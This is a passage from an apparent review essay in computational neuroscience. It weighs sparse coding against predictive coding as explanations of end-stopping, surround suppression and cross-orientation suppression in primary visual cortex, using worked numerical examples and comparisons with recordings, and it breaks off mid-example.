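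A careful map would include those regions in the receptive field, and a linear-nonlinear model based on that map would predict the end-stopping. This version of Rao and Ballard's model therefore does not explain how a region that evokes no response by itself can suppress the response to a stimulus elsewhere. For their tests with surrounding gratings and textures, they switched to a nonlinear network with a sparse penalty. In that network, a grating confined to the surround evoked only a small response.

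### What could separate the two accounts

The most direct test is to silence feedback from higher areas. The predictive coding simulation implies that most end-stopping should then disappear. Zhu and Rozell's network has no higher area, so the competition that produces its end-stopping should survive. In 1998 Hupé and colleagues reported that inactivating a higher visual area in anaesthetised monkeys reduced the suppression that surrounding stimuli cause in lower-area neurons. This favours a role for feedback, at least in surround effects.

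If end-stopping survived the loss of feedback, that would be strong evidence against the hierarchical account. If it weakened, sparse coding could still be right, because the V1 neurons that compete with the recorded cell may also rely on feedback. Sandell and Schiller found in 1982 that cooling the area above V1 in squirrel monkeys strongly affects responses in layer 6 of V1. If the competing neurons that prefer long bars are in that layer, cooling would weaken their responses and reduce their suppression of cells that prefer short bars.

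The same possibility complicates the experiment by Bolz and Gilbert. Jiang and Rao show the curves from that experiment beside those of a model unit before and after feedback is removed, and the two pairs look alike. But Bolz and Gilbert silenced layer 6, which is part of V1, rather than cutting feedback between areas. Predictive coding places representation units in the deep layers, so losing them could disrupt the error signal. In a sparse coding network, losing a competing unit tuned to long bars would also restore the response to a long bar in a unit tuned to short ones.

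Recording from many V1 neurons at once could distinguish the two accounts more decisively. In predictive coding, the error units are in layers 2/3, where end-stopped cells are especially abundant, and their responses should be brief. Representation units in layers 5 and 6 should keep firing while the bar is present. If some of those neurons had the same short receptive fields as the end-stopped cells and still responded steadily to long bars, that would support predictive coding. Under sparse coding, the neurons still active should instead have receptive fields that match the longer bar.

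Jiang and Rao cite recordings in which neurons in layers 2/3 of rodent V1 respond when what the animal sees does not match its own running. These recordings are evidence that some neurons in those layers signal errors, but they do not establish that end-stopped cells are among them.

Timing doesn't clearly show whether surround effects come from higher areas or from competition within V1. In alert monkeys, surround effects in layers 2/3 often don't appear until 80 to 100 ms after the stimulus, which could be because signals travel to higher areas and back. But competition within V1 can also be slow. In the three-pixel example, the short unit takes 6.2 time constants to fall silent, or about 74 ms with the 12 ms time constant that Zhu and Rozell use.

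The cortex could also use both mechanisms. A hierarchical network with a sparse penalty at its first level would have end-stopped error units, and competition among its representation units could make some of those end-stopped too. Removing a particular connection would not settle which objective the cortex minimises, because the equations of predictive coding can be rewritten so that lateral inhibition performs some of the computation otherwise done by feedback.

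## Surround suppression: how responses change with the size of a grating

The end-stopping simulation compares one model unit with one neuron, so it shows only that the model can produce the effect. Gratings allow a harder test because physiologists have measured how responses change with grating size in hundreds of V1 neurons. Zhu and Rozell compare the distributions from those measurements with the distributions from their 72 model units. Some match well, but only when the network has too little time to finish inference.

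### Size tuning and the suppression index

Experimenters measure size tuning by centring a circular patch of drifting grating on the receptive field, at the neuron's preferred orientation and spatial frequency, and varying the patch's diameter. *Nature and Interaction of Signals From the Receptive Field Center and Surround* (Cavanaugh, Bair and Movshon, 2002) reports such measurements in anaesthetised macaques, with patches from 0.15° to 15.7° across. In a typical cell, the firing rate came within 5% of its maximum at a diameter of 1.3°, then fell to a steady level as the patch grew.

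They express the fall as a suppression index, calculated in the same way as the strength of end-stopping:

SI = (R_opt − R_supp) / R_opt

R_opt is the largest response and R_supp is the response to very large patches. Of 305 neurons, 260 had an index above 0.1, and the mean was 0.38.

Zhu and Rozell use almost the same measure:

SI = 1 − a_min / a_peak

Here a_peak is the unit's largest response at a given contrast, and a_min is its smallest response at any size beyond the peak. The two formulas give different values when a response recovers slightly at the largest sizes, as it does in the unit they plot. The smallest response is then lower than the final one, so their index is higher. Their results section describes the index as the ratio of the suppressed response to the peak, which would give 1 for an unsuppressed unit, but the histograms follow the formula.

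A neuron's preferred grating size changes with contrast. Kapadia, Westheimer and Gilbert (1999), in *Dynamics of spatial summation in primary visual cortex of alert monkeys*, found that even the most conventional measures of receptive field size varied with contrast. Sceniak and colleagues (1999), in *Contrast's effect on spatial summation by macaque V1 neurons*, measured receptive fields that were on average 2.3 times as large at low contrast as at high contrast.

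The usual name for this change is receptive field expansion, but a neuron can prefer a larger grating without drawing on a larger region. Cavanaugh and colleagues model the response to a patch of diameter x as

R(x) = k_c L_c(x) / (1 + k_s L_s(x))

where L_c and L_s are the signals that an excitatory centre and a wider suppressive surround collect from the patch, and k_c and k_s are their gains. The centre and surround keep the same widths at every contrast. Changing only the gains accounts well for the shift in preferred size.

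### The model beside the recordings

Zhu and Rozell vary the grating's diameter from 1 to 16 pixels in one-pixel steps, at contrasts from 0.05 to 0.5. For each grating, they measure the part of the response that rises and falls at the drift frequency, as is standard for simple cells.

| Measure | Model | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of the suppression index | Peak at zero, the rest spread fairly evenly | The same shape in cat V1 |
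| Mean difference in the index between low and high contrast | 0.02 | 0.06 in macaque V1 |
| Mean ratio of preferred size at low contrast to that at high contrast | 1.16 | 2.3 in macaque V1 |

The cat data come from Walker, Ohzawa and Freeman (2000), who found little suppression in many cells. In macaques, however, Cavanaugh and colleagues found that 85% of the neurons in their sample lost more than a tenth of their peak response, and Jones and colleagues (2001) also found an unusually high share of suppressed cells. The model therefore matches one of several published distributions.

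The second row shows that the depth of suppression hardly depends on contrast, on average, in either the model or the macaque. Zhu and Rozell count this as a success because other functional models have had difficulty reproducing it. However, the result is not unique to sparse coding. *Extraclassical receptive field phenomena & short-range connectivity in V1*, which describes a circuit model of V1, also reports no systematic effect of contrast on suppression, and a distribution of suppression indices skewed towards low values. In that model the receptive field roughly doubles in size at low contrast, which is much closer to the recordings than the sparse coding model's 1.16.

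Units with larger dictionary elements tend to be suppressed less. Across the model's units, the suppression index and the size of the receptive field have a correlation of −0.89. Explaining away should produce this correlation, because a larger unit can replace a small one as the grating grows, but few units are large enough to replace a large one. Zhu and Rozell knew of no study that had measured this correlation in V1, but they cite indirect support, including a finding that cortical layers with larger receptive fields tend to have weaker suppression. Cavanaugh and colleagues found larger receptive fields and weaker suppression in layer 6, but neither difference was statistically significant. The edge of the image patch may inflate the model's correlation, because it limits how large the grating can get. If a unit responds best to a grating 14 pixels wide, there are only two larger sizes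 at which its response can fall.

Sparse coding matches the form of the suppression less well. As long as the same units stay active, each response in sparse inference is a weighted sum of pixels minus a constant, so a given surrounding ring subtracts the same amount whatever the contrast of the central patch. Cavanaugh and colleagues varied the contrasts of the patch and ring independently in 66 neurons to test whether the ring subtracted from the response or divided it. Subtraction fit best in fewer than a quarter of the neurons. The evidence of a mismatch is moderate, because the average error of the subtractive fit was 2.38, compared with 2.15 and 2.24 for two kinds of division, and the model can depart from pure subtraction when units switch on or off.

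### Why the preferred size grows too little

Zhu and Rozell suggest that the gap between 1.16 and 2.3 may come partly from how size is defined. They read the preferred size from the peak of each curve, whereas Sceniak and colleagues fitted each curve with a difference of Gaussians, which is a narrow bell-shaped region of excitation minus a broader one of inhibition. The choice of fit can matter a great deal, since the division model above describes expansion without changing the width of either region. Fitting the sparse coding model's curves with a difference of Gaussians would show how much of the gap comes from the definition, but Zhu and Rozell did not report such a fit.

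Zhu and Rozell also point to the model's lack of saturation at high contrast. Saturation could move the peak only if it acted before or during the competition. If it just compressed each unit's final output, the same grating would still give the largest response, and the peak would stay where it was. Compressing the output would also make the fall after the peak shallower at high contrast, which could spoil the match in the suppression index across contrasts. Some of the remedies they list, such as saturation in the lateral geniculate nucleus, would act early enough.

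Finally, Zhu and Rozell suggest that physiologists may have recorded from an unrepresentative set of neurons. Some studies do select their neurons. *Effect of Contrast on Visual Spatial Summation in Different Cell Categories* reports on 154 cells from cat V1 but excludes 40 from the analysis because they showed no surround suppression at high contrast. Zhu and Rozell also cite Song and Li (2008), who found that as many as 40% of cat V1 neurons preferred the same bar length at every contrast. But selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if 40% of neurons did not change and the rest averaged 2.3, the overall mean would be about 1.8.

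The simulation also limits how much a unit's preferred size can grow, because no grating can exceed 16 pixels. A unit that prefers 8 pixels at high contrast can at most double its preferred size. The size steps are also coarse. For a unit that prefers 6 pixels, a ratio of 1.16 is a shift of about one pixel. Part of the expansion in V1 may also come from its input, since contrast affects spatial integration in the lateral geniculate nucleus of alert macaques. The model's whitening filter is the same at every contrast, so it cannot contribute to the expansion.

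### Are competitors weaker at low contrast?

Zhu and Rozell attribute the expansion that does occur to weaker competition at low contrast, which lets the target's response keep growing as the grating gets larger.

This reasoning is incomplete. In the three-pixel example, one bright neighbour suppresses the short unit T proportionally more at a fifth of full contrast than at full contrast. The competitor L is weaker at the lower contrast, and its inhibition of T drops from 0.46 to 0.063. But T's response to the centre pixel alone drops by a larger factor, from 0.90 to 0.10, because the threshold λ subtracts the same 0.1 from a much smaller drive. The proportional suppression depends on the ratio of the inhibition to the part of the drive above the threshold.

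The point applies more generally because, at low enough contrast, only the unit with the strongest drive stays active. If a single competitor matches a large grating better than the target does, the competitor will respond while the target is silent, which is the opposite of expansion. Zhu and Rozell describe the competitors as cells that match the larger stimulus better, so their explanation cannot depend on each competitor having a stronger drive than the target.

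Expansion can occur if the competitors defeat the target only as a group. Take a three-pixel dictionary with these elements:

M = (1, 3, 1)/√11

P = (1, 1, 0)/√2

Q = (0, 1, 1)/√2

With λ = 0.1, sparse inference gives the following responses to a small bar and a large one:

| Image | Contrast | Drive of M | Drive of P and of Q | Response of M | Response of P and of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0 |
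| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1.51 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.88 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.071 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.151 | 0.141 | 0.051 | 0 |

At full contrast M responds only to the small bar, and at a tenth of that contrast it responds only to the large one. M matches the large bar better than P or Q does alone, but P and Q together reconstruct it more accurately than M can, using more total activity (1.75, compared with 1.41 for M alone). The gain in accuracy outweighs the extra activity at full contrast but not at low contrast.

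At full convergence, the sparse coding objective therefore produces expansion only with some dictionaries. Expansion depends in particular on whether the units that replace the target on a large grating are each stronger than the target or stronger only in combination.

Timing may also contribute. A unit that starts from rest and receives no inhibition reaches its threshold λ after τ ln(b/(b − λ)), where b is its drive. This takes 0.11 time constants if the drive is ten times the threshold and 2.4 if it is 1.1 times. Competition therefore starts later at low contrast, and less of it occurs if the network stops early.

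For T and L, if the network stops 2.5 time constants after the image appears, T keeps about 60% of its single-pixel response at full contrast and 55% at a contrast of 0.2. When inference finishes, T keeps 49% and 37%. Stopping early therefore removes most of the difference between the contrasts in this example but does not reverse it. Zhu and Rozell do not separate the effects of the dictionary and timing in the full model.

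### The fit depends on unfinished inference

In the grating simulations, the grating's phase jumps by about 32° every 2.5 time constants, and the network continues from its current state. Because the exact solution has different active units at different phases, the network's responses lag behind it throughout the cycle.

When Zhu and Rozell let the network settle, with the other settings unchanged, the distribution of the suppression index no longer resembled the recordings because an unrealistically large share of the units fell completely silent. They report that raising λ, solving the problem with a conventional algorithm or using faster time constants would often make the suppression too strong as well. They expect a larger dictionary to do the same.

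The most important qualification to the match in the table is that the sparse coding objective alone predicts far more complete suppression than V1 shows. Zhu and Rozell conclude that the objective is enough to produce nonclassical effects, but that a realistic spread in the strength of those effects also requires the network's dynamics with biological time constants.

A limit on convergence is biologically plausible because neurons take time to respond, and a moving stimulus keeps changing in the meantime. The simulated drift rate of about 3 Hz is typical of the rates cortical neurons prefer, and the time constant of 12 ms is within the physiological range that Zhu and Rozell cite. The time constant also agrees with an experiment that Obeid and Miller (2025) discuss in *Stabilized Supralinear Network Model of Responses to Surround Stimuli*, in which activity in mouse V1 decayed with a time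 constant of about 10 ms after experimenters abruptly silenced its thalamic input.

But the cited range for the time constant runs from 10 to 100 ms. At 100 ms, each frame would last only 0.3 time constants and the network would be much further from the solution. There is also no independent measurement of λ, which affects suppression just as strongly. A different network that minimised the same objective could produce a different spread of responses as it approached the solution, and Zhu and Rozell acknowledge that they do not know whether such a network would fit as well.

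The way Zhu and Rozell model the macaque data from Jones and colleagues further weakens the biological interpretation. To reproduce a population in which most cells are suppressed, they lower λ to 0.05 and run the network for 1,000 steps, or 1.2 seconds of model time. A 3 Hz grating completes more than three cycles in that time, so a real neuron would not have that long to process one phase. They suggest that different values of λ might reflect differences in species or anaesthesia, but this would not explain the longer run.

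The limit also does not apply to the end-stopping simulation, in which the network has time to settle, although the recordings by Rose used for comparison came from moving bars. On balance, biology imposes some limit, but its strength in the model is a fitted parameter.

Slowing the grating could test whether unfinished inference prevents complete suppression in many V1 neurons. If it does, more of them should fall silent at large sizes, provided that they still respond well to small, slow gratings. Suppression should also deepen during the first few tens of milliseconds after a still grating appears. If the suppression index were the same at all drift speeds, the mild suppression seen in many neurons would need another explanation.

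### Suppression in natural scenes

The model learns its dictionary from natural scenes, which are unlike gratings, so Del Giorno, Zhu and Rozell (2013) showed it natural movies in *A sparse coding model of V1 produces surround suppression effects*. They masked each movie to the size of a unit's classical receptive field, then enlarged the visible area to two or three times that size. For an example unit, they marked the frames in which the wider view significantly lowered or raised the response. Across units, the wider view increased lifetime sparseness.

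Sachdev and colleagues define lifetime sparseness as a property of a single neuron, which is high when the neuron stays silent for most stimuli and responds vigorously to a few. Population sparseness concerns the fraction of neurons that respond to one stimulus. The sparse coding objective penalises total activity separately for each image and contains no term for a unit's history, so it does not directly require the increase in lifetime sparseness found in the simulation.

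The increase has a counterpart in V1, where Vinje and Gallant reported in 2000 that naturalistic stimuli covering both the receptive field and its surround made responses sparser than stimuli confined to the field. The abstract by Del Giorno and colleagues gives the direction of the effect in the model but not its size, so it leaves open whether natural movies produce the same excess suppression as gratings when inference runs to completion.

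Intracellular recordings differ on whether inhibition rises during surround suppression. As Sachdev and colleagues recount, Haider and colleagues used naturalistic stimuli and attributed the lower activity to stronger inhibition. Ozeki and colleagues used gratings and found that excitation and inhibition fell together. In the end-stopping simulation, a suppressed unit receives more inhibition as the stimulus grows. If the model's inhibition corresponds to synaptic inhibition, this agrees with Haider and colleagues' result but not with Ozeki and colleagues'.

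Obeid and Miller reproduce the second result with a circuit whose local excitation is so strong that the circuit would be unstable without feedback inhibition. When the surround suppresses nearby excitatory cells, the inhibitory cells lose more excitation from these neighbors than they gain from distant cells, so they fire less too. Such a circuit might still carry out sparse inference, because Zhu and Rozell's model does not specify how real neurons would implement the competition.

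## Surrounds of other orientations and surrounds too distant to overlap

As a patch of grating grows, the added area has the same orientation as the part covering the receptive field. Rotating the grating in a ring around a fixed patch separates the effects of size and orientation. In a sparse coding network, the ring's effect should depend on its orientation, because elements of similar orientation overlap most. The effect should also fade with distance, as the overlap does. V1 neurons show the expected dependence on orientation, but surrounds affect them from much farther away than overlap can easily explain.

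### Parallel and orthogonal rings

Zhu and Rozell compare a model unit with a macaque neuron, using a central grating patch of two sizes. In both, when the patch is the preferred size, a surrounding ring of parallel grating suppresses the response and an orthogonal ring has almost no effect. When the patch is slightly larger, an orthogonal ring raises the response above its level for the patch alone. In the simulation, the larger patch has a radius one pixel greater than the preferred size, and the ring is 2 pixels wide and drifts in phase with the central grating.

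The facilitation ratio measures this increase across a population. It is the largest response at any ring orientation, divided by the response to the centre alone. Zhu and Rozell give these medians:

| | High contrast | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Macaque V1 | 1.44 | 1.71 |
| Model | 1.15 | 1.31 |

The ratio is higher at low contrast in both the model and the macaque, but the model's facilitation is less than half as large. Part of the gap may arise because choosing the largest of several noisy measurements inflates the ratio, which affects the recordings but not the noiseless simulated responses.

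In both the macaque and the model, a parallel surround suppresses the response most when the centre and surround both have high contrast. Some experiments in cats found that a parallel surround instead raised the response when the centre had low contrast. Zhu and Rozell reproduce this increase in a simulated unit after changing λ, so their standard settings do not reproduce every published result.

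### How overlap depends on orientation

Zhu and Rozell suggest that a parallel ring drives units whose elements overlap strongly with the recorded unit's element, while an orthogonal ring drives units whose elements overlap with it less. They traced the interactions for end-stopping but not for this effect, though a small calculation shows why their suggestion is plausible.

One horizontal element, for example, has three rows of three pixels, with row weights of −1, 2 and −1, scaled so that its overlap with itself is 1. A copy shifted one pixel along the element's axis overlaps the original by 0.67. The overlap falls to 0.33 at two pixels and to zero at three. A copy rotated by 90° in the original position has zero overlap, because its light and dark columns cancel along each row of the original. Shifting the rotated copy never makes the overlap larger than 0.06 in magnitude. An active unit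 can therefore inhibit a parallel neighbour strongly, but it has almost no direct effect on an orthogonal one.

An orthogonal ring suppresses little because its direct effects are weak. Zhu and Rozell mention that interactions in the model could, in general, produce facilitation through either excitation between units with a negative overlap or disinhibition. In disinhibition, a unit inhibits a competitor of the recorded unit, which reduces the inhibition on the recorded unit. Disinhibition also explains why the size of the central patch matters.

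Consider a row of four pixels, with λ = 0.1 and a dictionary of three elements:

T = (0, 1, 0, 0)

L = (1, 1, 1, 0)/√3

X = (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2

L overlaps with both T and X, but T and X do not overlap with each other. The fourth pixel represents the surround because it adds nothing to the drive of T or L.

| Image | Response of T | Response of L | Response of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
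| (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.61 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

When only the second pixel is lit in the centre, L is silent and does not inhibit T, so adding the surround does not change T's response. The larger centre activates L, which suppresses T. Adding the surround activates X, which inhibits L, and T recovers by 30%. This matches the finding that an orthogonal ring facilitates the response when the central patch is slightly too large. The effect depends on the overlap between the competitor, L, and the surround unit, X. This overlap is small for orthogonal elements, which could be one reason facilitation is weaker in the model than in the macaque.

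### Beyond the reach of overlap

Two elements that are far enough apart have zero overlap at every orientation, so the standard network has no direct connection between them. Capparelli and colleagues put the size of the elements in V1 at up to about 1° of visual angle, while surround effects extend to as much as 12°. They conclude that competition between overlapping elements can explain only a small part of the recorded effects, those with a small surround close to the receptive field.

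Zhu and Rozell concede that their model may seem unlikely to produce long-range effects. Their 16-pixel patches were too small to test for them, but they suggest that disinhibition might carry influence across larger distances. The four-pixel example shows that this can happen through one intermediate unit. But in a longer chain of positive overlaps, the effect changes sign at each step and generally shrinks. Every intermediate unit must also be active, so a wide blank gap between the centre and the surround would largely break the chain. Disinhibition is therefore a poor explanation for suppression that persists over many receptive field widths.

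Much larger dictionary elements would extend the overlap, but each V1 neuron receives direct input from only a small part of the visual field. Capparelli and colleagues instead keep the elements small and add links between distant ones.

### Linking neighbouring patches

The simplest version of their model has two image patches side by side, u and v, which share a dictionary Φ. Natural images contain contours that cross from one patch to the other, so a feature in one patch makes certain features in the other more likely. A matrix C stores these dependencies. The model describes each patch with two sets of numbers:

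b_u = a_u + C a_v

b_v = a_v + Cᵀ a_u

Here b_u is the full set of features in patch u, so its reconstruction is Φb_u. (This b is unrelated to the feedforward drive, which earlier equations wrote as bᵢ.) The term C a_v is the part that the neighbouring patch implies, and a_u is what remains to be added. The objective penalises only the a coefficients:

E = ‖s_u − Φb_u‖² + ‖s_v − Φb_v‖² + λₐ(Σ|a_u| + Σ|a_v|) + λ_C‖C‖²

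A contour that continues across the border needs less total activity in a, because part of each half can be predicted from the other. Capparelli and colleagues first learned a dictionary of 1,024 elements with C set to zero, then held the dictionary fixed and learned C from pairs of neighbouring patches.

The equation for a_u derived from this objective includes the image in patch v, which a V1 neuron with a small receptive field could not access directly. Capparelli and colleagues remove this term by replacing the distant image with its reconstruction. Each population a then receives the image in its own patch, and distant information arrives only through the activity of other neurons. They state that the resulting network has the same resting points as gradient descent on E. With λₐ above zero, this can be only approximately true, because the removed term is generally zero only when the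 neighbouring patch is reconstructed perfectly.

In the network, a and b become two populations of neurons. Population a receives the image and sends long-range signals to population b in the other patch. Population b inhibits population a locally, with strengths set by the overlaps in Φ. When the network settles, each active unit's correlation with the local residual equals the threshold in population a, as usual.

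The smallest possible case has one element per patch, representing a piece of the same contour, with a link of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5:

| Contour in centre patch | Contour in surround patch | Centre unit in a | Centre unit in b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

When the centre is strong, the surround suppresses the unit in a, because the contour in the other patch already accounts for part of the centre. The unit in b keeps its response. When the centre is too weak to activate the unit in a, the surround raises the response of the unit in b from zero. The same surround can thus suppress or facilitate, depending on the strength of the centre and on which population the experimenter records. The last row also implies that some neurons should respond to the surround alone.

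After training, the strongest links in C connect units with similar preferred orientations. Links between units aligned along their preferred orientation are 26% stronger on average than links between units that lie side by side. Within a patch, similar elements inhibit each other, but across patches they tend to excite each other when their light and dark regions match at the border. Long-range axons in V1 also mainly connect neurons with similar orientation preferences. This agreement is good evidence for the model because C was trained on natural images, without anatomical data.

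### What the long-range links change

Capparelli and colleagues tested 490 units from eight trained versions of the model, using drifting gratings. They measured size tuning with the suppression index:

| | Share with an index below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Cat V1 | 44% |
| Population a, with long-range links | 38% |
| Population a, without them | 64% |

The links bring population a close to the recordings. In population b, they mostly reduce suppression.

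However, the 64% figure is weak evidence against standard sparse coding. Setting C to zero prevents anything outside a patch from affecting the units inside it, which is a stricter limit than the standard model imposes on a larger image. Zhu and Rozell reproduced the shape of the same cat distribution without long-range links, and their model produced too much suppression when they ran inference to completion.

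Recordings in cats had found three kinds of neuron that respond differently to the orientation of a surrounding ring. Some are suppressed equally at all ring orientations, some are suppressed most by a ring parallel to the centre, and others are suppressed most when the ring's orientation differs slightly from the centre's. The model contains units of all three kinds, with or without the links. The links increase the maximum suppression of the orientation-tuned units in population a and produce strong facilitation in population b. Capparelli and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain why one laboratory reported strong facilitation by orthogonal surrounds and another found only a moderate release from suppression. The suggestion is testable because the two populations might occupy different cortical layers, but the model does not determine which ones.

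The links' role is clearest in the effects of contrast. In roughly 30% of cat V1 neurons, a high-contrast surround aligned with the centre facilitates the response to a low-contrast centre and suppresses the response to a high-contrast one. In the model, the proportion of suppressed units also rises with the centre's contrast, and the proportions for population b match the recordings quantitatively. Most of this rise disappears without the links. The comparison is imperfect because any change above 1% in the model counts as facilitation or suppression, a threshold too low to use with noisy recordings.

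*Sparse Deep Predictive Coding captures contour integration capabilities of the early visual system* (Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues, 2019) instead extends sparse coding over longer distances by adding a second layer. The first layer represents V1 and the second represents V2, the next visual area. Each layer performs sparse inference, and the second sends predictions back to the first, as in Rao and Ballard's predictive coding. After training on natural images, the second layer's elements cover regions about three times as wide as the first layer's and represent longer edges.

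Boutin and colleagues mapped first-layer activity around places where units responded strongly to one orientation. Compared with a network without feedback, activity was 16% higher beyond the two ends of the preferred orientation, where a contour would continue, slightly lower to either side, and 28% lower at the centre. These maps summarise activity in natural images, so they do not directly predict how a unit would respond to a ring added around a grating.

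### Stimulating neurons with light

In all these models, similar neurons compete, at least when their receptive fields overlap. Optogenetics can test this directly. Experimenters modify neurons to fire in response to light, then stimulate chosen cells and record the effect on others. Chettih and Harvey did this with single neurons in mouse V1 in 2019 and, according to Capparelli and colleagues, found a prominent inhibitory influence between neurons with similar tuning. Sparse coding requires such inhibition between neurons that represent overlapping patterns.

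Later work stimulated groups of neurons with holography, which shapes light to reach several chosen cells at once. *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex* reports broad suppression with some activation nearby. The suppression was much less specific to similarly tuned neurons than in the single-neuron work. The net effect depended on whether the stimulated group was compact or spread out.

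This is a difficulty for the locally competitive algorithm, in which inhibition adds up across active units, so ten similar neurons should suppress a similar neighbour more than one does. But the paper also points out that in the earlier experiments, the animals were shown visual stimuli while their neurons were stimulated. In the algorithm, a unit with no visual input has no response to suppress, so competition would have no visible effect. A fair test would stimulate the same groups with and without an image that drives their neighbours.

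*Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* provides more specific support. Holographic stimulation of somatostatin-expressing inhibitory neurons suppressed excitatory neurons with similar orientation tuning more than those with orthogonal tuning. Excitatory neurons could therefore compete through these inhibitory cells, without needing the direct inhibition in the model's equations.

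Competition of this kind can arise without a sparse coding objective. *Learning excitatory-inhibitory neuronal assemblies in recurrent networks* describes a simulation that learns the connections to and from inhibitory neurons. After learning, exciting one neuron suppresses others with similar tuning, even though similarly tuned excitatory neurons in V1 also tend to excite each other. *Theory of neuronal perturbome in cortical networks* (Sadeh and Clopath, 2020) uses models to show how one neuron's influence depends on the pattern of connections, which helps in interpreting conflicting experiments. *Contextual modulation emerges by integrating feedforward and feedback processing in mouse visual cortex* (Di Santo, Dipoppa and colleagues) presents a newer circuit model with three types of inhibitory neuron that accounts for the main standard forms of surround effect.

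A more distinctive test of sparse coding would compare pairs of neurons that have the same orientation tuning but differ in how much their receptive fields overlap. The standard model predicts direct suppression only where the fields overlap, while Capparelli and colleagues' model also predicts mostly excitation between aligned fields that are farther apart.

### Surrounds that continue the pattern

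Natural images present a more serious challenge. In *Pattern completion and disruption characterize contextual modulation in mouse visual cortex*, Fu, Shrinivasan and colleagues (2023) recorded from thousands of V1 neurons while awake mice viewed whole photographs and photographs masked to a central region. They trained an artificial neural network to predict the responses, then used it to generate the image that should excite each neuron most. They kept that image fixed in the centre and generated one surround to raise the response as much as possible and another to lower it.

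The next day, they showed these images to the same mice. The exciting surround significantly raised the response of 28.4% of 960 neurons and lowered that of 2.6%. The inhibiting surround lowered the response of 55.1% of 510 neurons and raised that of 0.4%, so suppression was still the more common effect. Unexpectedly, the exciting surrounds tended to continue the central pattern, while the inhibiting ones tended to interrupt it.

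Fu and colleagues checked this impression by extrapolating each central image outwards. In the trained network, the extrapolated surrounds evoked population responses more like those to the exciting surrounds than those to the inhibiting ones. In a control experiment, the surround still modulated responses when a gap separated it from the centre, so the effect does not come only from pixels at the edge of the receptive field.

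Standard sparse coding predicts roughly the opposite, because a continuation of the pattern should activate competitors and so suppress the recorded unit. A surround could also excite the unit in the standard model, but it should do so by weakening those competitors, for example by interrupting the pattern. Fu and colleagues conclude that redundancy reduction and predictive coding cannot explain their findings. Their results are equally strong evidence that competition between overlapping elements does not completely explain surround effects.

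The finding does not overturn the earlier work with gratings. By 2026 the group had extended the method to macaque V1, with similar results, and its trained networks for both species also predicted the classical responses to gratings. The 2024 version, *Pattern completion and disruption characterize contextual modulation in the visual cortex* by Fu, Shrinivasan and colleagues, limits the macaque finding to the near surround. The results with gratings and natural images may differ because a ring of grating repeats the central pattern on every side, whereas a natural continuation may extend mainly along a contour. In Boutin and colleagues' model, feedback raises activity beyond the ends of a contour and lowers it at the sides, which suggests why this difference could matter.

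Results from artificial networks trained on images are less uniform. *Generalizing biological surround suppression based on center surround similarity via deep neural network models* changed the colours of the central image and recomputed the most suppressive surround. For many units, the new surround matched the new colours, so similarity between centre and surround can still predict suppression in some systems.

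Fu and colleagues explain their results with a Bayesian model of six neurons, three for vertical patterns and three for horizontal ones. In the model, a higher area estimates the overall orientation of the scene and raises the activity of neurons that prefer that orientation. A matching surround strengthens the response at the centre by making the estimate more certain.

This is a smaller departure from sparse coding than it may seem. The standard penalty, λΣ|aᵢ|, treats features as if they occurred independently, but in natural scenes one piece of contour makes an aligned piece nearby more likely. The matrix C, the second layer in Boutin and colleagues' network and the orientation estimate in the Bayesian model all add such dependencies. But Capparelli and colleagues' model does not clearly explain the new data either. In their simulations, aligned surrounds facilitate most often when the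 centre is faint, whereas Fu and colleagues found facilitation with each neuron's best central image.

Some V1 neurons even respond to context when their receptive fields receive no stimulus, as population b does in the two-patch example. *Contextual drive of neuronal responses in mouse V1 in the absence of feedforward input* reports that these responses begin late and are strongest in the layers that receive feedback. The Scientist's *How the Brain Sees Illusions* describes how researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Allen Institute identified neurons that respond to illusory contours, the edges that people see where an image contains only gaps. Stimulating those neurons with light, without any image, recreated the activity pattern for the illusory contour. Recurrent connections in V1 can evidently complete a pattern as well as suppress alternatives.

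Recordings from macaque V1 suggest that overlap helps determine which kind of interaction occurs. *Relating natural image statistics to patterns of response* (2025) examines how the responses of two neurons vary together. A probabilistic model of natural images predicted that enlarging an image would make this variation less correlated for neurons with overlapping receptive fields and more correlated for neurons with offset ones, and the recordings confirmed both predictions. These results concern shared variability rather than average firing rates, so they are not a direct measure of suppression, but they support treating overlapping and distant features differently.

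## Cross-orientation suppression: why a second grating weakens the response

In cross-orientation suppression, a second grating placed directly over a neuron's preferred one weakens the neuron's response. The sparse coding model explains this less well than it explains surround effects, even though in surround effects the stimulus has to influence the neuron from a distance. The model's suppression depends on contrast in the right way but is much too weak, and several experiments suggest that much of the actual suppression arises before cortical neurons begin to compete.

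### The plaid experiment

A test grating at the neuron's preferred orientation and a mask grating at right angles to it together form a plaid. In *Suppression without Inhibition in Visual Cortex*, Freeman, Durand and colleagues (2002) note that the mask suppresses the response most clearly when the mask has high contrast. Priebe and Ferster report that in cats, the mask reduced firing by 29% when the test grating had high contrast and by 89% when the test grating had low contrast.

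Mouse neurons vary more. Barbera, Priebe and Glickfeld (2022), in *Feedforward mechanisms of cross-orientation interactions in mouse V1*, measured the effect with a masking index:

MI = (plaid − (test + mask)) / (plaid + (test + mask))

Each word stands for the response to that stimulus. The index is negative when the response to the plaid is smaller than the sum of the responses to each grating alone. The mean across 1,426 neurons was −0.44. A single neuron with that index would respond to the plaid at 39% of the sum. But some neurons responded to the plaid more strongly than the sum, so a complete explanation has to allow for facilitation as well as suppression.

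### Competition needs an element that overlaps both gratings

Competition between units does not produce cross-orientation suppression automatically. Let a two-number image stand for the strengths of the two gratings, so that (1, 0) is the test alone and (1, 1) is the test with an equally strong mask. Take λ = 0.1 and a dictionary with one element for each grating:

V = (1, 0)

H = (0, 1)

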